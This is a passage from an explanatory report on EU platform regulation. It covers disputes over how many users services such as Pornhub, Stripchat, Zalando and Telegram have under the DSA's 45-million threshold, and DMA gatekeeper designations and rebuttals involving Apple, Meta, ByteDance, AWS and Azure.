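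An honest method could explain much of the gap between 32 million and 75 million. Few people log in to watch pornography, and some use private browsing or several devices, so one person can look like several visitors. A firm that removes these duplicates will get a lower number than one that doesn't. But Pornhub would be below the threshold only if Similarweb's figure were at least two thirds too high, which seems less likely than an undercount by Pornhub. Biometric Update gives Aylo little chance because the site has long been among the twenty most visited in the world. That argument is weaker, since world rankings reveal little about users in the EU.

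Even if the Commission is right about the number, that would not prove Aylo knowingly misreported it. No court has found that it did, and the proceedings the Commission opened against Pornhub in May 2025 concern the protection of minors. The table lists three fines, against X, Temu and AliExpress, which all report far more than 45 million users, so none of the fines can have been for underreporting users to stay below the threshold.

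The low figure still delayed Pornhub's designation, which came eight months after that of the first 19 services. An undercount can have this effect whether or not it is deliberate, and there is no sign yet of a penalty for undercounting. Late designation doesn't always mean the count was low, though. The Commission designated XVideos on the same day as Pornhub, and XVideos reports 160 million users.

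### Stripchat's removal

The Commission also placed Stripchat, a live-video porn site, in the upper tier on 20 December 2023. Its operator, Technius, had used Similarweb data in its first declaration to the Commission. After the designation, Technius published figures below 45 million, but several outside data sources contradicted them. In July 2024 Similarweb revised its estimates, putting Stripchat clearly below the threshold. The Commission ended the designation on 27 May 2025.

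Article 33 provides for removing a service's designation after an uninterrupted year below 45 million users, but the Commission removed Stripchat's only about ten months after Similarweb's revision. The Commission presumably accepted that Stripchat had been below the threshold since May 2024 at the latest, roughly a month after the duties began to apply.

That helps Technius, which argues that Stripchat should never have been in the upper tier. Brandstätter (2025), in *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*, reported in November that Technius was asking the General Court to annul the original decision on the basis of the new data. If Technius wins, it could recover the supervisory fees it paid. It filed a second case, over the fee itself, on 3 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Technius filed lawsuit over supervisory fee applicable to Stripchat*). The free-expression group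 ARTICLE 19 has intervened on the Commission's side and argues in *EU Court of Justice* that the Commission must thoroughly investigate any attempt to avoid designation.

The Commission also continued to scrutinize Stripchat after removing it from the upper tier. It opened proceedings against the service on the day of the removal and issued preliminary findings in March 2026.

The Commission used Similarweb's estimates to reject Pornhub's own count, and a revision by the same company led to Stripchat losing its designation. A commercial estimate that its publisher can revise at any time can therefore determine whether a service near the threshold has to pay for audits. The revision does not make the Pornhub decision wrong, because 75 million leaves a much wider margin for error. Reuters' *EU designates XNXX as very large online platform under Digital Services Act* (2024) reported that the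 Commission designated XNXX at an average of 45 million users, which is exactly the DSA's minimum. XNXX's operator also sued, but the court removed the case from its register in February 2026, according to the DSA Observatory's *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)*.

### Telegram and the services that give no number

The messaging app Telegram reported 41 million EU users for the six months to February 2024. Growth of 10% would have taken it over the threshold. According to Cyprus Mail, a Commission spokesman said in May 2024 that officials were in touch with Telegram and monitoring developments.

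Nine months later, Virkkunen (2025) gave a member of the European Parliament a written reply, *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*. She confirmed that Telegram was not designated and that Belgium's regulator supervised it because its legal representative is there, and said the Commission looks closely at platforms whose EU user numbers are growing. Telegram was still not in the Commission's table in November 2026. It does not seem to have published an exact figure since, and the Commission has not announced a conclusion about whether 41 million was right.

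Telegram may have more EU users than it reports without having misreported anything. The WhatsApp decision confirms that private chats don't count, and Virkkunen's answer leaves the status of Telegram's various kinds of groups to the DSA's definitions. Checking the figure would require Telegram's own data on how many people see its public channels. A count just under the threshold is a reason for suspicion, but no public evidence contradicts it.

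Other services say only that they are below the threshold, which leaves outsiders no figure to check. In February 2023 Spotify published only that it had "less than 45 million" users. Hoppy's *Digital Services Act* (2024), a notice on a small website, gives its average as "well below 45 million". By contrast, Airbnb's *Information on average monthly active recipients in the European Union* gives about 33.5 million for the six months to January 2024. A Commission spokesperson complained in 2023 about platforms that published only estimates, saying "a number is a number". But Article 24(2) requires "information on" average monthly active recipients, and a firm could argue that "below 45 million" is information.

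Vague statements also make it hard to look for bunching below the threshold, as private user counts do in India. The designated services offer only a partial check. If firms near the threshold were trimming their counts, few would report a number just above it, yet XNXX, LinkedIn and Roblox all report between 45 and 47 million. This is weak evidence against trimming, since three services are a small sample and others may have trimmed their counts to stay below the threshold.

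### The Commission's verdict on its own threshold

The lawmakers who adopted the DSA asked for an early check on whether the threshold captures the services that create systemic risks, meaning risks to society as a whole. In a review published on 17 November 2025, the Commission concluded that the threshold "has met its original purpose and is well calibrated" and left it unchanged.

The Commission gave several reasons. It had designated more services than it forecast when it proposed the law, ranging from app stores to pornography sites. It cited Temu and Shein, neither of which ran a marketplace in the EU when the DSA was adopted, as proof that designation is "fast and effective". It also judged that the legal definitions of platform and search engine could cover new kinds of service, though it may revisit this because of generative AI.

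The review is convincing on large services. Every well-known social network and marketplace with a huge EU audience is on the list, and moving the threshold by a few million would change little. The speed is less impressive, because both marketplaces had more than twice the threshold number of users at around the time the duties reached them, though ten and 13 months may be fast for a regulator.

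The argument that the threshold captures the risky services is close to circular. The Commission treats a service as a systemic risk because it reaches 45 million people, then counts the services that reach 45 million people as evidence that the threshold finds systemic risks. A real test would have examined how much harm services below the threshold do. The review's assessment of the threshold names no such service, such as Telegram, and omits Broughton Micova's point in the CERRE paper about platforms that dominate a single small country.

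The assessment also does not address the quality of the counts. It reports one termination without naming Stripchat or explaining what went wrong, and it omits the dispute with Pornhub. Both problems come from the lack of a set counting method, which the Commission could provide under Article 33(3) without changing the law. With a rule on minimum visit length, duplicate devices and the use of outside estimates, Aylo and Similarweb would at least be trying to measure the same thing, though they could still disagree about the data. The Commission's next evaluation of the DSA is due by 17 November 2027.

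## EU court cases over who counts as a user

A firm that disputes its designation under the DSA sues the European Commission in the EU General Court. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, but only on points of law. The General Court has decided three designation cases so far, ruling against Zalando, Amazon and the operator of Stripchat. The Commission lost two cases that Meta and TikTok brought over the fees it charges designated services. All these cases except Amazon's were largely about how to count users.

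### Zalando's two kinds of customer

Zalando, an online fashion shop, sells its own goods (Zalando Retail) and lets other sellers offer theirs on the same site through its Partner Programme. Zalando and the European Commission agreed that the DSA did not apply to Zalando Retail, because it covers only services that store information for other people. They disagreed about how many of the site's 83 million monthly visitors used the Partner Programme, which the DSA did cover.

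Zalando counted about 30 million users, a figure it based on the gross value of partners' sales, according to Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation*. Thirty million is 36% of 83.3 million, so Zalando seems to have assumed that partners accounted for 36% of visitors because they brought in 36% of sales.

The General Court dismissed Zalando's case on 3 September 2025 and held that sales were the wrong measure of its user numbers. The DSA defines an active recipient as someone who asks a platform to host information or is exposed to information it hosts. Recital 77 in the law's explanatory preamble adds that the person need not click, comment, share or buy. A shopper who scrolls past a partner's coat and then buys Zalando's own shoes therefore counts, although the partner earned nothing from the visit.

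A rough calculation, which is not the court's, shows why exposure gives a much higher number than sales. Suppose 36% of the products on the site come from partners, and each visitor sees *n* products at random. The share of visitors who see at least one partner product is

1 − 0.64^*n*

If each visitor sees one product, the share who see a partner's product is 36%, or 30 million people. With two products it is 59%, or 49 million, which is already above the threshold. With five it is 89%, or 74 million. The true number would be lower than the formula gives, because shoppers don't browse at random and someone who wants a brand that only Zalando sells may see few partner goods. But Zalando's figure is consistent with every visitor seeing only one product.

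Zalando could not tell which of its 83 million visitors had seen a partner's listing, so the court let the Commission treat them all as exposed. According to the court's press release, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the problem was the design of the site. When Zalando and a partner sold the same product, it had a single page with one set of text and photographs, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing, for example, a size. To get below 45 million, Zalando would have had to show that more than 38 million visitors saw nothing from a partner.

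Zalando also argued that the Partner Programme was not hosting, because Zalando checks and edits what partners submit. Under older EU case law, a site that actively helps present sellers' goods can lose its protection as a host. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, the court held that this case law does not define hosting under the DSA, and that the information still came at least partly from the partners.

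The Commission could count users of WhatsApp's Channels feature separately, but a hybrid service that mixes its regulated and unregulated parts may have all its users counted. An online shop near the threshold that lists both its own goods and its partners' therefore has good reason to record whose listings each visitor sees, or to give its partners separate pages.

### Overestimates and underestimates

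The court left the choice of method to each provider, within limits. A provider may remove duplicates and accidental visits that exposed nobody to any content. It may also ignore very short visits, and Zalando had set its minimum at 10 seconds. But it may not leave out people who saw the content merely because they:

- had not registered or bought anything;
- refused cookies;
- used the mobile app rather than the website;
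- were inactive for a while, such as 30 minutes;
- were in a member state where the firm does not operate or deliver.

A provider that can't identify duplicates or bots without collecting more personal data has to leave them in its user count, which makes the number too high. In an article for the DSA Observatory, Marie-José Garot of IE University explains that the court accepted this because designation depends on whether a service is over the threshold, not on the exact number. The court saw no harm in an overestimate, whereas an underestimate would defeat the law's purpose by keeping a large service out of the upper tier.

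This reasoning works for a service that has 150 million users and reports 200 million, but not for one that has 40 million and reports 50 million, because the error alone puts that service in the upper tier. The exact count affects a service's tier only when the service is near the threshold.

A better defence is that only the provider can record what its visitors see. If doubtful cases were decided in the provider's favour, it would gain from keeping poor records. The court's rule disadvantages services that deliberately collect little data, such as the Archive of Our Own, the fan fiction site that Tushnet discusses. The DSA does not require such a site to track its readers, but one that cannot recognize a returning reader has to report a higher number of users.

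Mason Hayes & Curran also point out that the court noted, without criticism, that many providers state only that they have fewer than 45 million users. They think this seems to settle whether a provider has to publish an exact figure. That may be too strong, since the court could dismiss Zalando's case without deciding the question.

### Zalando's challenge to the threshold itself

Zalando also argued that Article 33, the DSA's designation rule, was unlawful. eucrim's *Case T-348/23* records that a German e-commerce trade association supported Zalando, while the European Parliament, the Council and the European Information Society Institute supported the Commission.

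Zalando argued from legal certainty that a firm cannot know whether it is over a threshold if nobody has told it how to count. On its corporate site, it complained that some platforms had reported visitors and others logged-in customers. The court replied that a law must be clear and precise but need not remove every doubt. It said the definition has to be flexible because services differ, and that each provider is responsible for choosing a reliable method that does not underestimate its users. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) adds that the court did not think it mattered that the Commission had never issued the counting method the Digital Services Act (DSA) allows for, or that the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) gives more detailed instructions for a similar count.

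On equal treatment, Zalando argued that firms using different methods would get different results, some too high and others too low. The court answered that a provider that undercounts is breaking the DSA, and that this does not make the DSA unlawful. This is legally correct but doesn't help Zalando much, because Zalando can't see how its competitors count, and even the Commission may have to rely on outside estimates, as the Pornhub dispute shows.

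Zalando argued that the threshold was disproportionate because a count of users doesn't show which platforms are dangerous, and a qualitative test would do so better. The court asked only whether the threshold was "manifestly inappropriate". It held that it was not, because a marketplace with 45 million users can expose a significant part of the EU's population to dangerous or illegal products. The court also rejected Zalando's complaint that the count included people who had seen no partner goods, since Zalando was free to exclude them if it had a reliable way to do so.

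The proportionality test is lenient. The court held that lawmakers were allowed to use user numbers as a proxy for risk, but did not decide whether they are a good one. The evidence on over-inclusion and under-inclusion is therefore as relevant to legislators as before the ruling.

### Amazon

Amazon challenged the law rather than its user count. According to heise online's *Classification as VLOP*, it did not think third-party sellers' goods on its store posed a systemic risk. It also argued that the extra duties violated its fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. The General Court of the European Union dismissed the case in its *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber) of 19 November 2025* (2025). It accepted that the duties interfere with that freedom but held that the interference was justified, because lawmakers could reasonably regard very large marketplaces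 as a source of systemic risk.

Earlier in the case, Amazon won a temporary order suspending its duty to publish an archive of its advertisements, but the Court of Justice overturned the order.

### The Meta and TikTok fees

The annual supervisory fee covers the Commission's costs. Each service's share must be proportionate to its average monthly active recipients, so the Commission needs comparable figures. For the 2023 fees, it decided the providers' own figures were not comparable, because they used different methods and data, and some claimed confidentiality. It instead used estimates from two companies, Similarweb and Sensor Tower, and described its method in an annex to each fee decision.

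Meta and TikTok sued the Commission. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the providers' own figures, or asked for more data if it doubted them. It also objected that the Commission had created a second counting method, which gave a different number from the one used for designation.

The General Court of the European Union ruled on both cases on 10 September 2025. In TikTok's case, its *Judgment of the General Court (First Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2025) allowed the Commission to use one method for all services and to rely on outside estimates. The court reasoned that a fee depends on each service's size relative to the others, not on its absolute number of users.

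An estimate can be accurate enough for setting a fee but too inaccurate for designation. Suppose a method overstates every service's audience by half. Services with 200, 100 and 50 million users would appear to have 300, 150 and 75 million, but their shares of the fee would not change. A service with 35 million users, however, would appear to have 52.5 million and would be wrongly placed in the upper tier.

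The Commission lost because it had put the method in the wrong kind of document. The DSA requires it to set out the detailed fee method in a delegated act. This is a type of EU regulation on which the Commission must consult experts from every member state, and the Parliament and the Council can object to it. The Commission's 2023 delegated act on fees listed possible sources of user data but did not explain how to count users. The Commission argued that it would have to update a detailed method every year and that the data included business secrets. The court rejected these arguments, partly because the DSA already allows for the method to change with technology.

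The judges annulled the decisions on this ground alone, so they did not rule on TikTok's complaint that the method discriminated between platforms. They also did not decide whether the estimates were accurate.

A week earlier, the same court had told Zalando that the lack of a delegated act was no defence. The two results are compatible because the DSA says that the Commission "may" adopt a counting method for designation but "shall" adopt one for fees. In the fee cases, however, the court held that average monthly active recipients must mean the same thing throughout the DSA. Garot concludes that the Commission now has to adopt one method for every purpose. She also cites the law professor Martin Husovec, who noted the irony that the Commission's original proposal for the DSA would have made the method compulsory, while the final text made it optional. The judgment concerns only fees, but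 the Commission would struggle to defend having an official method for fees and none for designation.

### The missing method

The Commission does not appear to have adopted the delegated act, so there is still no official counting method. The court kept the annulled fee decisions in force until the Commission replaces them, for at most 12 months. Under the judgments, those months run from the day the rulings become final, although Garot counts them from the date of the judgments. The 12 months have not begun because the Commission's appeals are pending. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment* dates the Meta appeal to 20 November 2025. If the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in mid-2027, the Commission would have until mid-2028 to replace the decisions, five years after the first designations.

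The Commission has meanwhile continued to charge fees under the 2023 act. It charged €54.8 million in 2025, and every provider paid on time, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). But eleven court cases over the fees were pending in March 2026, and by then Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat's operator had joined Meta and TikTok in suing.

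The rulings settle part of what a counting method would have to do, such as include people who see content without clicking on it. They don't settle how long a visit must last, because the court accepted that minimums can differ with the nature of the service. A method would also matter to services far below the threshold, because some national regulators use the same count. Ireland's media regulator, for example, uses it for some of its levies, according to A&L Goodbody.

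### Stripchat and Pornhub

The court applied its approach to a closer case on 14 October 2026, when it dismissed Technius's challenge to the 2023 designation of Stripchat, the platform it operates. The Commission had ended the designation in 2025, but the court held that Technius still had an interest in a ruling, according to InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026). Technius had argued, among other things, that the threshold breached legal certainty and equal treatment and that the Commission had not properly heard the company.

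According to *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA*, on the Italian news site Punto Informatico, Technius put its average user count at 31.8 million after excluding "bounce" visits, in which a person arrives and leaves without going further. The Commission said this artificially reduced the number and put the average at about 62 million. The court accepted the Commission's method. This is consistent with the Zalando ruling, since a person who watches a video on the first page and leaves has still been exposed to it, although some bounces are surely accidental clicks.

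The Commission's figure also stood after Similarweb revised its estimates in 2024. EU courts normally judge a decision on the information available when the authority made it. Under that rule, better data that appears later can get a firm out of the tier but can't show that the Commission was wrong to put it there.

Pornhub's case was still pending on 18 October 2026, eleven months after the hearing, according to EU Law Analysis. The earlier rulings make it harder for Aylo to win. In the fee cases, the court accepted outside estimates and noted that the DSA lists the same sources of data for designation. Aylo can still argue that Similarweb's figure is wrong, which those judgments didn't address. XVideos also sued over its designation, but Garot reports that the court removed that case from its register in February 2026.

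In each of these disputes over numbers, the two counts are on opposite sides of the threshold:

| Service | Provider's count | Higher count | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zalando | about 30 million | 83 million (Commission) | Whether to count everyone on a mixed site |
| Stripchat | 31.8 million | about 62 million (Commission) | Whether to remove bounce visits |
| Pornhub | 32 to 33 million | about 75 million (Similarweb) | Not public; possibly duplicates |

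In each of the three disputes, the higher user count is two to three times the provider's own. Any threshold from 34 million to 61 million would have led to the same disputes, because every provider's count would still have been below it and every higher count above it. For these services, the counting method mattered far more than the level of the threshold. A law that sets a threshold without specifying how to count users can therefore leave it unclear which services it covers.

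### The appeals

None of the designation or fee rulings is final yet:

| Case | General Court | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Zalando, designation | Zalando lost, 3 September 2025 | Zalando's appeal pending |
| Meta and TikTok, 2023 fees | Commission lost, 10 September 2025 | Commission's appeals pending |
| Amazon, designation | Amazon lost, 19 November 2025 | Appeals by Amazon and the Commission pending |
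| Stripchat, designation | Technius lost, 14 October 2026 | Technius can appeal until late December |
| Pornhub, designation | Hearing in November 2025 | No judgment yet |

Of the cases over who counts as a user, Zalando's appeal could have the largest effect. Zalando filed it on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. Foo reported for Reuters that Zalando considers the General Court's reading of third-party content too broad and says it would affect many industries. Its six grounds of appeal include the claims that the court wrongly presumed users had been exposed to such content and reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

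Zalando's best argument seems to be about the burden of proof. The presumption is reasonable for a site where partners supply over a third of the sales, because most visitors probably see partner goods. It would be much less reasonable for a shop with 60 million visitors where partners supply 1% of the products. If each visitor saw 20 products at random, about 18% of them, or 11 million people, would see a partner's listing. But if the shop kept no record of who saw what, the Commission could be allowed to count all 60 million under the General Court's reasoning. Brandstätter expects the EU court's rulings on the pending challenges to clarify the position of smaller and hybrid services, if those rulings require the Commission to give more detail on the calculation.

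## The EU's gatekeeper thresholds and the right to rebut them

Under the DSA, Zalando could not leave the upper tier by showing that its shop posed little risk. Under the EU's other main platform law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), crossing the thresholds creates only a rebuttable presumption that a firm is a gatekeeper, so the firm can argue that it isn't. The EU's AI Act uses a similar presumption based on the computing power used to train a model.

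The DMA deals with market power rather than harmful content. It applies to gatekeepers, which are firms the Commission designates because other businesses need their services to reach customers. Each designation names particular "core platform services", which fall into a fixed list of categories including search engines, app stores, social networks, messaging, browsers, operating systems, online advertising and cloud computing. At the end of 2025, seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) had 23 such services between them, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Among other things, a gatekeeper must ask users before combining their data across services, let them uninstall its apps, and make its operating system work with other companies' devices. The Commission fined Meta €200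 million in April 2025 for breaking the rule on combining data.

### The combined test

Article 3 of the DMA sets three qualitative requirements for gatekeepers, with numerical thresholds for each. If a firm meets the thresholds for a requirement, the Commission presumes that it meets the requirement.

| Requirement | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
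| An important gateway for businesses to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Those user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

A firm has to exceed several thresholds at once, which is close to what Goldman and Miers recommend, although either turnover or market value is enough for the financial one. ByteDance met the market value threshold but not the turnover one, according to Wolters Kluwer's legal blog post *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*. A law that counted only European revenue would not have covered TikTok.

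A firm that meets the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months and supply its figures for each service. The Commission then has 45 working days to decide, and the duties apply six months after designation. Under the DSA, by contrast, a firm publishes its count and waits for the Commission to act.

The three-year condition makes the test slow for new services. Suppose a service passes 45 million users in January 2024 and stays above that number. It completes its third full year there at the end of 2026. Its owner can take until the end of February 2027 to notify the Commission, which can take until about early May to decide. The duties then start in early November, nearly four years after the service passed the threshold. The Commission can act sooner if the service's position will foreseeably become entrenched, but it then has to make the case without the presumption.

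### The counting annex

Unlike the DSA, the DMA sets out an official counting method in an annex that has the same legal force as the rest of the law. For a messaging service, an end user is anyone who started or took part in a communication at least once in the month. A business user is a business that communicated directly with an end user at least once in the year. One person can count as a user of several services.

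A firm counts its own users and must make the best estimate it can. For Messenger, Meta gave the Commission data on business users from September 2020 and, at the Commission's request, extrapolated it to 2020 through 2022. Meta later complained in court that the Commission had relied on a single week. The judges replied that Meta had supplied the data and had offered nothing better. The weakness of the estimate hardly mattered, because Messenger had millions of business users and the threshold is 10,000. Zalando's and Stripchat's cases, by contrast, depended on the counting method.

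Under the annex, a firm's services in different categories always count as distinct, while those in the same category count as distinct only if end users or businesses use them for different purposes.

### One service or several

In the first section, the owner of an imaginary video app escaped a threshold by splitting the app in two. Article 13 of the DMA, its anti-circumvention rule, prohibits firms from dividing a service to get below the thresholds, and the Commission can still designate a firm that does so.

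In 2023 Apple told the Commission that its five app stores, for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Apple TV, were already separate services and that only the iPhone store met the thresholds. It similarly presented its Safari browser as three browsers. The Commission treated the five stores as one service and the three browsers as another. Apple went to court over the App Store but did not contest the Safari designation.

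Apple lost in the General Court of the European Union on 8 July 2026. *Judgment of the General Court* (2026) holds that the DMA defines an app store by what it does, whatever device it runs on. People and developers use all five of Apple's stores for the same purpose, to buy and sell apps. Apple had submitted evidence that the stores differ in how often people visit them, what they download and how large the catalogues are. According to the court's press release, *Digital services* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), these differences relate mainly to the devices. The judges added that Article 13 lets the Commission consider every relevant factor when it decides whether several services are really one.

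By contrast, the Commission accepts that Apple's operating systems are separate services, because each controls the basic functions of particular hardware.

The ruling makes it hard to avoid the threshold by relabelling a service. But the court described the stores' purpose so broadly that almost any two app stores would share it. As a result, the Apple TV store is in the upper tier, although few businesses are likely to depend on it. Apple also objected that any future store, such as the one for its Vision Pro headset, would be covered automatically. The court answered that the designation covers only the stores Apple had notified, and that Apple can ask for a review if the facts change.

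Meta argued that Messenger was just Facebook's chat function, not a separate service. Winning this argument would not have taken Facebook out of the gatekeeper tier, but it could have spared Messenger the DMA's duty to work with rival messaging services, which applies only to messaging services listed in a gatekeeper's designation.

In its *Judgment of the General Court* (2026) of 3 June, the General Court of the European Union upheld the designation of Meta's Messenger, which it treated as a service separate from Facebook. Most people reach Messenger through its own mobile app, and they can use it with a deactivated Facebook account. Meta sells businesses tools made for Messenger and lists it beside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in its financial reports. Meta pointed out that everyone who sends messages on Messenger has a Facebook account, and that at least 80% of Messenger's monthly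 users also used Facebook's other features. The court said this only showed that Meta had chosen to require a Facebook login. The chat functions of TikTok and LinkedIn lacked the features that made Messenger a separate service.

Meta also warned that this approach discourages firms from turning a feature into a separate app. That is plausible, because the separate app was a large part of the case against Meta. The court replied that Article 3 does not make innovation a criterion for designation.

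### What a rebuttal has to show

Under Article 3(5), a firm that meets the thresholds can argue in its notification that it "exceptionally" does not meet the requirements for gatekeeper status. The Commission can accept the arguments, reject them, or open a market investigation, which it tries to finish within five months. It may reject arguments that do not "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the thresholds create.

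A firm's rebuttal arguments have to relate directly to the numbers. The Commission can consider how far and for how many years a service has exceeded the thresholds, how many countries the firm operates in, and how important the service is compared with the overall scale of activity. The EU courts require a "high degree of plausibility", and a firm can't bring evidence to court that it left out of its rebuttal.

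Messenger's case shows how demanding rebuttal is. Meta told the Commission that Messenger carried at most 5% of communication between businesses and consumers, because most of it takes place by phone and email. The court agreed that this kind of evidence could be relevant, but Meta had used a method from competition law without explaining why it suited this test. Meta also said that 73% of people use more than one messaging service, but that figure covered only Germany in 2021. Even a good argument about email would have had to outweigh Messenger's number of business users, which was far above the threshold.

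### TikTok's failed rebuttal

ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and argued that it was not a gatekeeper despite its numbers. The Commission rejected the arguments without an investigation and designated it for TikTok on 5 September. ByteDance sued and lost on 17 July 2024. The court's press release, Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024), summarizes the arguments:

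- **Market value.** ByteDance said that its value came mainly from China and that its EU turnover was low. The court held that its global value, together with TikTok's many EU users, reflected its financial capacity and its potential to make money from those users.
- **Dependence.** It said that many TikTok users also use other networks and that it had no wider ecosystem to lock them in. The court pointed to TikTok's rapid growth to half the size of Facebook and Instagram, and to the time that young people in particular spend on it.
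- **Durability.** It said that it was a challenger whose format Meta and Alphabet had copied with Reels and Shorts. The court agreed that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but found that it had since strengthened its position despite the copies.

ByteDance's argument about China seems the strongest of the three, since the requirement concerns the EU market. The court partly accepted it, finding that a firm could in principle use low EU turnover to rebut the presumption and that the Commission was wrong to dismiss it as irrelevant. But ByteDance had to show that something stopped it from using its Chinese wealth in Europe, and it produced no evidence of this. It is hard to see what would have been enough other than a legal barrier to moving the money.

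The case is now before the EU's highest court. The hearing took place on 12 May 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Hearing*) before the Grand Chamber, which takes the court's most important cases (The Next Web, *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status*, 2026). ByteDance argues that the General Court set the bar too high and that plausible evidence should be enough to require an investigation. Advocate General Biondi, who advises the judges, proposed on 15 October that they dismiss the appeal. His opinion isn't binding and covers only part of ByteDance's case. The court has not yet ruled, and the duties apply to TikTok in the meantime.

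*The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) examines Advocate General Biondi's opinion, which keeps the "high degree of plausibility" standard and says that a rebuttal must be compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses. But Biondi concludes that if a firm meets that standard, the Commission can't reject its arguments without an investigation. In its June judgment on Meta, the General Court had read the same provision as leaving the Commission a choice. If the Court of Justice follows Biondi, firms whose rebuttals meet the standard will have a right to an investigation.

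Schrepel objects that the standard has no basis in competition law, where the authority bears the burden of proof and firms can bring new evidence to court. He found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" in only one of 1,061 EU judgments, the ByteDance ruling. The DMA was meant to avoid long competition cases, so putting the burden on firms that exceed the thresholds is reasonable. The ban on later evidence is harder to defend. A firm has to guess which facts the Commission will find important, and ByteDance learned only from the designation decision that the Commission thought it had an ecosystem.

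### Marketplace without its businesses

Facebook Marketplace stopped being covered by the gatekeeper rules because Meta changed the service itself. Meta maintained that Marketplace, the part of Facebook where people sell things, was for private individuals. It kept no official count of business sellers, so the Commission adapted a proxy that Meta had used internally. The Commission counted "power sellers", users who posted at least 28 listings in some month of the year, with at least 80% of them in one category. By this measure, Marketplace had more than 100,000 business users in each year from 2020 to 2022, over ten times the threshold.

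On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the Commission's decision, Meta introduced a monthly limit of 20 listings per category, and five for vehicles, car parts and property. Users could no longer count as power sellers, because a user with 28 listings needs at least 23 in one category to reach 80%. The change brought the proxy to zero, but it didn't prove that the dealers had left, since a furniture dealer could still list 20 sofas a month.

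The Commission designated Marketplace anyway. Meta took further measures in December 2023 and January 2024, including removing the business users the Commission had identified. On 5 March 2024, two days before the duties began, it asked the Commission to take Marketplace off the list. The Commission agreed on 23 April 2025, after finding that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. Marketplace was the first service to leave the DMA's upper tier.

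Meta still pursued its case over the original designation, and in June 2026 the General Court annulled the designation for two reasons. The first was that the Commission had used the wrong period. It had said that only information from the last three financial years counted, so changes made in 2023 were irrelevant, but it abandoned that argument at the hearing. The three-year period is correct for user numbers, but whether Marketplace was a service for businesses depended on the facts on the day of the decision.

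The other reason was that the Commission had not explained its decision. It described the limits as future changes, although Meta had told it on 3 August that they were already in place. It said only that some people could still be business users "depending on the factual circumstances". In court it cited the 240 listings a year, but that argument was not in the decision.

The judges annulled the decision without finding that Marketplace had no business users. The annulment still matters to Meta because it applies from the start, while the 2025 removal applied only from then on. The DMA's duties had covered Marketplace for more than 13 months under an unlawful decision.

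This differs from avoiding the thresholds by splitting a service, because the DMA protects businesses that depend on a platform, and a marketplace with very few businesses has few to protect. Some of the 100,000 power sellers were probably private individuals clearing out their homes, but the rest were businesses that lost a place to sell because of a law meant to help them.

### Rebuttals that worked

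At least nine services have met the quantitative thresholds but avoided designation. In 2023 the Commission accepted the arguments against designating Samsung's browser, Google's Gmail and Microsoft's Outlook without an investigation. It opened investigations into Apple's iMessage and into Microsoft's Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising, and decided in February 2024 not to designate any of them. On 27 November 2025 Apple notified Apple Ads and Apple Maps and argued that neither was an important gateway. The Commission agreed on 5 February 2026.

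A large number of users does not prove that businesses depend on a service. Edge comes with Windows, so it can have tens of millions of users while most people who visit a given website use another browser. The presumption doesn't account for this, but a company can show it in a rebuttal.

Meta argued that the exemptions were inconsistent, since Gmail and Outlook each had several million business and end users. The court replied that Meta had compared only the numbers and not the circumstances in which the services operated. This answered Meta's complaint about unequal treatment, but the court did not decide whether the Commission was right to exempt Gmail. Competitors can also challenge exemptions. Opera, which makes a rival browser, has sued over the decision not to designate Microsoft for Edge, and the case was still pending in May 2026.

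Apple also asked the court to rule that iMessage was not the kind of messaging service the DMA covers. The court declared these claims inadmissible in July 2026, because that classification imposes no duties unless the Commission lists the service. If the Commission looks at iMessage again, it will have to make a new assessment.

### AWS and Azure

The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the numerical thresholds if it finds, after an investigation, that the service meets the DMA's three qualitative requirements. The Commission bears the burden of proof in these cases. It first used this power in April 2024 to designate iPadOS, the iPad's operating system, which counted as a separate service from iOS and fell short of the thresholds on its own.

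Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, which rent computing power to other companies, are the two largest cloud providers in the EU, yet both missed the thresholds. This is probably because the test is designed for services that consumers open themselves. Someone who books a flight on an airline's website may be relying on AWS without being its user.

The Commission opened investigations into AWS and Microsoft Azure on 18 November 2025. It issued preliminary findings on 25 June 2026, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026), and designated both services on 8 December. Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, bulut bilişim hizmetlerinde Amazon ve Microsoft'u "eşik bekçisi" olarak belirledi* reports that the Commission noted that the two companies had led the cloud market for nearly 20 years and that firms in travel, health, finance and retail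 use their services to serve consumers. Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers* adds that the Commission weighed size, user numbers, lock-in and the cost of switching, and found that proprietary technical features make it hard to change provider. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply.

### Accuracy and time

| Procedure | Services | Result | Time to decision |
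|---|---|---|---|
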